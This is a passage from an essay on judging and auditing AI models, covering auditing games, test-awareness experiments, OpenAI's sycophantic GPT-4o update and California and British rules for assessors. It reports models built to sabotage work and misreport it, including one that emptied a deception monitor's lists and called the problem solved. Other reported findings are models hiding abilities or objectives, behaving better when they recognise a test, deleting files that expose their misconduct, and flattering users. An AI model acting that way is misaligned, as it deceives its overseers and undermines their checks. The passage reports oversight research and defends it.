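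The highest of these probabilities rises in a fairly regular way as the number of requests grows. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests works once in 1,000 attempts, or 10⁻³, and the most dangerous of 1,000 requests works once in 100, or 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, it will be about −1.33 for 10,000 requests, a probability of about 4.6%, and about −0.89 for 100,000, a probability of about 13%. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in their test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

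They tried the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. Across all tests of this kind, they underestimated the danger about a third of the time, which would have made a developer who relied on those forecasts overconfident.

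The method extends a test by a factor of up to about 1,000. Going from 1,000 requests to the billions that a popular model receives would require a factor of a million or more, and nobody has checked whether the method works at that scale. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, though they point out that attackers adapt. In most of their experiments, they read the probabilities directly from the model. Ordinary users can't do this, and although they could send the same request 500 times instead, hardly anyone would.

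### Looking for a planted fault

All these calculations only work if someone can recognise the behaviour. Researchers test this ability with auditing games, in which one team secretly gives a model a fault and another team tries to identify it. The first team knows what the fault is, so it can score the second.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to have the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to keep that objective secret. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

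Anthropic then had AI agents play the same game many times to find out which tools mattered. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, partly because agents stuck with their first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a program for searching the model's training data were key to winning.

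Access to a model's weights is separate from access to its training data, and a company could give an auditor one without the other. Ordinary users have neither. An auditor without the weights may still find the documents that taught the model its objective by searching the training data. So if an auditor with both wins the game, her success is weak evidence that she needed to study the model's internals.

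*AuditBench* allows a cleaner comparison because it adds one tool at a time and none of the tools searches the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a Llama model from Meta to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the model it was auditing and write that model's system prompt, much as a person can. At the end it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

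| What the auditor could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and having the model continue varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and having the model write varied messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and writing the start of the model's answers to varied questions | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and reports from an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
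| Conversation, and shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box tools, but they don't resemble ordinary use, because most chatbot apps don't let users write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format.

The results depended on how skilfully the auditor used these tools. In the versions that did best, a helper model wrote many varied inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than conversation. The auditor never tried plain text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. This supports the testing specialists' claim that an assessor has to know how to get the most out of a method.

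Access to the internals helped with some models. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among the models that were easiest to audit. One of these models was biased against AI regulation, but only when it discussed particular laws. The auditor found this bias in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI policy and criticism of governments. Two of the black-box tools, however, led it to the answer in 15 runs.

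These results do not show that interpretability is unnecessary. A human researcher might get more from a list of features than Haiku 4.5 did. In another case, the tool showed features for programming competitions, a strong clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. With the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat conversation by more than about two percentage points. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, as Nanda warned.

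Results for particular behaviours are more useful for judging ordinary use. Conversation alone reliably revealed models that flattered their users, promoted themselves or tried to form an emotional bond. It revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It rarely revealed a model that gave people from Anthropic nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally.

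Users can see flattery in almost any conversation with a model that flatters everyone, but if a model favours Anthropic's staff, other people won't see this however long they talk to it. It is also hard for users to notice a model agreeing with their mistakes, because they usually don't know they are wrong, and the model would also agree with them if they were right.

Unlike ordinary users, this auditor also knew there was something to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers tried to distinguish models that were hiding some of their abilities from models that were not. They could not do so reliably, even when they could examine the models' activations.

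### A saboteur that few users would meet

Anthropic uses Claude to help build later versions of Claude, so it needs to know whether a model would sabotage that work. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage it and mixed them with two that were not. In one case, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitored other models for signs of deception. It emptied the program's lists of what to look for and reported that the problem was solved.

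The three models mostly sabotaged Anthropic's own work. On programming tasks from outside users, two of them committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time, and sabotage was rarer still on requests unrelated to Anthropic or programming. Someone who used one of these models for letters and recipes would have had almost no chance of discovering that it sabotaged other work, and could truthfully have described it as pleasant and reliable.

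In the audit, a testing program put each model through about 2,100 staged conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge the results, and he classified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, so this is good but not overwhelming evidence.

On its own, the program exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but its final reports omitted those conversations. The average scores didn't distinguish those two either, because the innocent models in the game also showed scattered misbehavior. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

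Bowman's success gives some support to the view that long experience with models is valuable, because he had to notice which strange behaviour mattered. But a program had designed the conversations he read to bring out sabotage, so he needed the program as well as his own judgement. The three sabotaging models also did not try to hide from the audit. Treutlein and colleagues say the next step is to study models that do hide, or that notice they are being tested.

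### Models that recognise a test

A test like Bowman's can mislead if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. A developer can't find this out by repeating the test, since the model may recognise it every time. When testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic instead looked for the internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test, suppressed that activity, and watched whether the model behaved worse.

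The researchers used 100 staged situations that gave the model a motive and an opportunity to do wrong. In one, company emails show that a scan will soon expose the model's own misconduct, and that for a short time the model could delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in more than 80% of the situations and misbehaved in none.

They then picked 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed to be related to tests or fiction, such as the difference between reading "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They shifted the activations away from one direction at a time. Each shift made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. Most shifts gave a rate of misbehavior between 0% and 5%, and the worst raised it to 8–9%. In the situation with the files, the model had at first refused to delete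 them, without mentioning a test. After one of the shifts, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

By the rule of three, a model that misbehaves in none of 100 situations could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to 3%. A rate of 8–9% therefore looks like a real change, although picking the worst of 14 results exaggerates its size. The researchers also made shifts of the same size in ten random directions, and none caused any misbehaviour. This makes it less likely that the model behaved badly simply because it was disturbed.

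Anthropic gives other reasons for caution. A shift might have weakened the model's ethical reasoning along with its suspicion, or made it take whatever action was available without thinking. In a different set of situations, about financial crime, no shift produced any misbehaviour. Even the worst result was below the score of about 11% that the older Sonnet 4 received on the same 100 situations without a shift. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also really improved. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, was less sure. It could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained some of the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025).

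Later models have made this problem more pressing. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says it did not publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised the scenarios so often that the company didn't trust them to show how it would really behave. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic extended the suppression experiment to tests of deception, flattery and knowledge of biology. It found "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

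One of the better arguments for learning from ordinary use is that a model has less reason to behave unusually well when it isn't being tested, as when someone wants help with her tax return. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model both the opportunity and an incentive to do something terrible, such as destroying evidence. A test can create that situation, but may not make it convincing.

Developers can try to get evidence from both real use and controlled tests. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, which mentioned tests more often than other recent models, Anthropic used it inside the company and also tested it in closed environments that it believed the model could not tell from real use. The results looked good. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the company had in effect realised that its usual tests were mostly useless and stopped relying on them. That may be too harsh, but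 staff who use a model for real work provide evidence that a test can't, as long as somebody checks what the model did.

### The update that felt slightly off

The best-known case of people successfully judging a model by feel comes from OpenAI. Before the company releases a new version of a model, some of its experienced staff talk to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". In April 2025 they tried an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of them felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

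The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company chose to rely on these results over the feeling that contradicted them. It began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day.

The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

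OpenAI admits that releasing the update was the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. One change in the update rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which may have worsened the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the vibe checks. OpenAI has since promised that such impressions can block a release even when the metrics look good.

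The experienced testers noticed something that the measurements did not detect, but they didn't identify the danger. OpenAI says that its testers were not explicitly looking for sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Someone still had to work out that what they had noticed might harm a person in a mental health crisis.

The case is less favourable to ordinary users. Those in the trial used the same sycophantic model, and their responses gave OpenAI a reason to release it. Flattery is pleasant, unlike a wrong answer that the user notices, so a company that counts satisfied users may count the harm as a success. Yet within two days of the full release, the reaction helped to convince OpenAI that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. The trial may have missed the problem partly because of what the company measured, since OpenAI says it used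 the wrong signals for detecting sycophancy.

One correct warning also doesn't show how reliable such feelings are. People remember this one because it came true. Suppose the testers had judged 20 updates, two of them bad, and had felt uneasy about both bad ones and six good ones. Their unease would have been right only one time in four. Looking into it would still have been worth a few days' delay, given how many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI could measure the real rate by having its testers write down their impressions before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

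### Which dangers show

Ordinary use is good at revealing things a model does often, to most people, that they can recognise. These include its tone, how readily it refuses, whether it flatters, and the mistakes it regularly makes on subjects the user knows. An experienced user may notice a change in any of these before a test detects it, as OpenAI's testers did.

Ordinary use is a poor way to discover rare behaviour, unless somebody gathers reports from many users. It also misses behaviour that depends on a situation most users are never in. In one extreme case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, and usually repeated the attack when Anthropic restarted the test from the same point. Such an attack might still look extremely rare when averaged over all the conversations people have with a model. Ordinary use also reveals little about dangerous abilities, because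 few people try to bring them out.

If Dalrymple had 30 short conversations with a new model in his two hours and saw nothing wrong, he could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 10% of such conversations. He could reply that he is judging the model's character rather than counting incidents, on the view that bad traits occur together. If they always did, he would be right not to wait for rare events, because a model willing to sabotage its developer would also show it in small ways in a conversation about poetry.

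Emergent misalignment is evidence that bad traits sometimes spread like this. But two of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models seldom did anything blatant outside the work they had learned to sabotage, which suggests that bad traits needn't spread. The researchers had also trained the saboteurs on ordinary requests with normal answers, however, and this may have kept the sabotage contained. How much a user can learn about a model's rare behaviour from a pleasant conversation depends on which pattern is more common when a fault arises by accident, and nobody has shown that yet.

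## Whom laws, laboratories and governments accept as qualified assessors

Governments and AI companies have to decide whose assessments to accept before researchers have settled who judges models best, and until recently they relied mostly on reputation. For example, METR didn't need a licence to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and Samuel Bowman didn't pass an official examination before he audited Anthropic's models.

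People built such reputations on forums like LessWrong, in mentoring programmes like MATS, and at small nonprofits, where others in the field could read and judge their work. A LessWrong post, *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, shows how informal this still is. It sorts out the many activities that people call third-party risk assessment, which its author had discussed with two well-known researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano. In the comments, a reader trying to get into AI safety was grateful for an honest picture of the work.

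A community like this can recognise ability without requiring credentials, much as virologists came to accept Mark Harrington, an AIDS activist who had studied German art and film. But its members mostly judge one another, and an outsider such as a health minister cannot easily tell whose posts deserve respect.

By October 2026, politicians were turning to evaluators as a new class of professionals, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. After AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests that year, the heads of the leading AI companies promised to let outsiders evaluate their models. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, but nobody had agreed on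 what qualified a person to be an evaluator.

### The rules so far

In practice, AI companies choose their own assessors. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up, use outside assessors "where appropriate". The companies' own teams do the main assessment, and they may bring in outsiders to check it or to supply expertise they lack. They consider the assessors' qualifications when deciding how deep the outside assessment should go.

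California has begun to take part of this decision away from them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*) requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The second (CalMatters, *AB 1405*) creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls that state law requires for an AI system must register first. Later in September, Newsom told the agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's own deadline, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

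Neither law requires an AI company to hire an assessor, and SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement. A company might still want an assessment, because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from a model. California had dropped compulsory audits once before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, records that, to address opposition, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

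In November 2026, a report that Newsom had ordered recommended making independent testing compulsory. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the report is titled "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" and isn't binding. The state would license verification organisations, which would turn its safety standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or technical expertise.

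Britain has no such law, but it has a plan to make this kind of checking, which it calls AI assurance, a profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the plan in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), under the Starmer government, which has since left office. The table compares the roadmap with the Californian texts.

| Text | Skill | Methods | Independence | Access |
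|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Staff with "sufficient technical expertise" | Applicants list the tests and methods they would use | Payment can't depend on the result | No rule |
| AB 1405 | A team whose members have the necessary skills between them | Auditors describe their procedures and the basis for any claim that these are accurate | Auditors can't check their own work | Auditors report important gaps in their access |
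| California's November report | A licence that the state can revoke | Verifiers turn state standards into tests | The state might assign assessors to companies | Enough access to the models |
| British roadmap | A skills framework, to be developed | Too early to certify | No specific rule | Requirements to be worked out |

### What counts as skill

Neither California law requires a degree, a set number of years in the field or publications. The survey of AI risk specialists described earlier had stricter formal criteria, since it asked for relevant work experience or publications. SB 813 leaves the agency to decide what expertise is "sufficient", so who qualifies will depend more on the criteria due in May 2027 than on the law itself.

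The agency must consult widely, and those it may ask include consumer groups, trade unions, universities and auditors. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will help to define who is competent to assess them. An engineer from one company might object to a rule that favours a rival, but she has less reason to object to a rule that is easy on them all.

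AB 1405 requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise that the subject calls for. This is sensible because one person can rarely judge a model's capability, its propensity, the harm that would follow and the safeguards. A team assessing whether a model would help criminals attack hospitals could include an evaluator, someone who writes exploits and someone who has run a hospital network. *Expected AI expertise for external assessors*, a private certification scheme's guidelines, similarly accepts that there may be no single assessor with every skill it lists. But a team also needs someone who understands the others' work well enough to notice when their conclusions are inconsistent, and AB 1405 doesn't mention this.

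The British government asked the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to help find out what auditors need to know. The research found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, law and ethics, and the sector where the company will use the system. People who audit a company's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. All auditors must be able to judge effects on society as well as technical compliance. These findings come close to the view that assessors must know the setting where the harm would happen.

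Experience of using models isn't on any of these lists. It could count under AB 1405 as one of the skills that a team needs, and a firm might well hire someone skilled at prompting to get the best work out of a model. But she would have to convince the firm of her skill, and a thousand hours of conversation wouldn't qualify her by themselves. An auditor that registers must also describe the basis for any claim it makes that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Dalrymple would have trouble doing this, because he admits that he can't transfer his evidence to anyone else.

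An auditor who makes no such claims might not have to describe anything. The law also doesn't tell the agency to check the descriptions, and registration is not an endorsement. The registry will show the public who audits AI systems and how they describe their work, but not which of them are good at it.

SB 813 lets the agency ask verification organisations for evidence of competence, and the criteria could also include a practical test. For example, the agency could give each applicant five models, some with a planted fault, and ask which are faulty and what the fault is, much as Anthropic did with Bowman. Such a test would also be fair to people without conventional credentials, such as self-taught users, because the result would depend on whether they found the faults. It would cost money, and somebody would have to keep making new models, because applicants would soon learn about the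 old ones.

Officials chose a different sort of expert to advise on the November report. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists four advisers: Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who became the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI; Alondra Nelson, a professor who used to run the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute. They know a great deal about government and technology, but none of them is known mainly for testing models. That may be right for people who write rules, because they need to be able to question evaluators but not to do the evaluators' work.

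### Audit firms and research groups

Accountants have an easier route than anyone else into AI auditing in California. Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant who follows the profession's standards counts as meeting the law's requirements on independence and on the skills of the team. Those standards include competence, so an accounting firm must still assign people who can do the work. If the state agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board might therefore have to decide whether a team tried hard enough to elicit a model's ability to write malware.

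The White House accord of September 2026 leaves the choice of assessor much more open, according to Avani Desai's Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if governments required accreditation. Desai writes that the companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators check their internal controls. But the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

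She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest, and have their work independently reviewed. In her account, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's governance, controls and evidence. She says neither kind of experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. She cites as a promising step a new service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

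An audit firm is most useful when somebody has already decided what a company should do. Suppose a developer promises that two people will check every route to the internet, and sign to confirm it, before a cyber test begins. An auditor can pick 60 tests at random and look for both signatures. If all 60 have both, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the share of tests missing a signature. This routine check might have caught the connection that Anthropic and Irregular left open, and even a very good researcher might not think to do it.

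Checking that an assessor followed a procedure is much less useful when nobody knows what the right procedure is. An auditor who had applied METR's usual scoring rule to GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours and could have shown that she followed the rule exactly. METR saw that the model's cheating had made the figure meaningless. Noticing this takes someone who designs such tests and knows how they fail, and nobody could have covered it in a checklist beforehand.

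The British government considered three ways to raise quality: registering or certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It preferred to start with individuals. It thought that certifying methods too early might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and that certificates could make it harder for firms to change their methods as they learned more. It also thought it might be too early to set up a regulated body and a professional standard, so it planned to help develop a skills framework first.

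UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is working out how to accredit organisations for a narrower purpose, which is certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that a company has an orderly system for managing its AI. The company could still release a model that helps people make weapons, because the standard doesn't cover the model itself.

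### Who pays the assessor

Most outside assessors work under contract to the company whose models they assess. SB 813 allows this at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. An assessor can still have a financial reason to avoid a harsh report. Suppose she earns $500,000 a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would add 30 percentage points to the chance of losing next year's contract. Her fee for this year is safe, but the harsh report would cost her $150,000 on average.

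Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI laboratories. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears the same from evaluators who want companies to let them back in, and she wonders what they avoid saying as a result. In the comments under the LessWrong post, a member of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. Such an organisation can speak more freely, but if a developer cut it off, it could study only what the public can use.

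Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to the rating of bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. California's November report suggests that the state consider choosing the assessor for each company. Either change would make evaluators less likely to lose work for writing a harsh report. In their letter, the researchers ask for less. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and they want companies to admit several groups, so that one group's silence would be easier to notice.

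The prospect of a job at the audited company creates a similar conflict. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so they could apply as soon as it ends. A longer ban might have deterred some qualified people from becoming auditors, since AI companies employ many of the people who know how to test models.

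### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Several proposals would put outside evaluators inside AI companies. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that Newsom asked his advisers in the order whether the largest developers should have to keep a verification organisation on site. In Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would also embed outside evaluators. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), OpenAI backs the bill, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar arrangements.

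An embedded evaluator could see things that a two-week test before release would miss. She could follow a model through training, read records of near-misses, and ask why the company dropped a test that gave bad results. This is close to the deep access that METR thought outsiders would need to tell whether a model was hiding its misbehaviour. The letter's signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own safety staff.

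The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, advises that audits examine a company's incentives as well as its technology. Examining incentives would require skills that a model tester may lack. Someone who has studied how organisations hide bad news from themselves might do it better than someone who can interpret a model's activations.

An embedded evaluator who eats lunch with a company's engineers every day may come to share their view of what is normal, which is the danger Alfour sees in long conversations with models. She would learn more than a visitor, but a regulator would have reason to rotate her out after a year or two, or to have someone who had never met the engineers review her conclusions.

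Knowledge alone also doesn't give her any power. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now directs the Center's work on AI governance, argues that outside testers can't change what companies do unless other measures back them up. The November report proposes one such measure, which would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe. An assessor's mistake could then shut down a safe model or leave a dangerous one running, which is a reason to be stricter about who may make such a judgement.

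### Too few people

The roadmap counts 524 companies with about 12,500 employees in Britain's assurance industry, but independent firms are a relatively small part of it. Assurance firms report difficulty finding people with the full range of skills, and they mostly train auditors themselves because suitable courses are expensive or of little practical use. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but the government found it hard to judge their quality, and no accredited body issues any of them. *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of whether to professionalise the field, describes the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc. By June 2026, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, was leading the work on professional standards, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

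When assessors are scarce, strict entry requirements can leave some models unassessed. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and a proper assessment takes a team two months. Five teams could just manage all 30. If stricter criteria disqualified two of the teams, the other three could assess only 18 models, leaving 12 unassessed. Whether this made the public safer would depend on how bad the disqualified teams' assessments were.

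The same difficulty came up while the European Union was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The think tank interface wanted the code to require outside assessment by default, with an exemption for a developer who could find no qualified assessor in a four-week search. Under such a rule, a strict definition of "qualified" keeps out incompetent assessors but also makes it easier for a developer to find nobody and proceed without outside assessment. The think tank expected compulsory assessment to ease the shortage over time, because steady demand would encourage more people to enter the field and bring down the cost.

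Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which he co-wrote with colleagues, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

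### People who know everyday harms

California's November report covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Its advisers argue that once the state has a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk, evaluating models for other harms will be easier.

The Center for Democracy and Technology is less confident. It notes that the industry's proposals also mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. It warns of capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulators, and of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competitors. In its guidelines, it calls for experts on privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety.

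If the first licences go to experts in pathogens and malware, they will probably write the tests, train their successors and sit on the committees that define competence. A counsellor who has seen how a flattering chatbot affects someone in crisis might then struggle to qualify, although she would have recognised the danger of the GPT-4o update sooner than a virologist. AB 1405's rule on collective skills would let a team include her, but only if someone had decided that the audit should cover mental health.

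An earlier group of advisers to Newsom had valued outside evaluators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a draft of which Hadfield had reviewed. Their argument comes closer than any other official one to the view that knowledge is scattered among users. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* quotes the report as saying that "thousands of individuals" are willing to evaluate risks, far more than companies employ or hire to do so. The advisers also thought outsiders were more diverse than developers, who often have little in common with the people their products harm most.

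They therefore wanted to protect people who test models without an invitation. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, they complained that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, and they supported a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for independent evaluation. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also asked for legal protection.

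Under a safe harbour, nobody has to decide in advance who is an expert. Anyone may look for faults, and others check the findings. This works well for showing that a danger exists, because a fault that others can reproduce is real whoever found it, but it works badly for showing that a model is safe. The value of a report that finds no faults depends on how well the assessors searched, so a regulator has good reason to ask about their training, their methods and who paid them.

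California's two laws of 2026 mostly cover the second kind of report. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report their own firm for breaking the rules. Neither law protects users if a company bans them for testing its model and publishing what they found.
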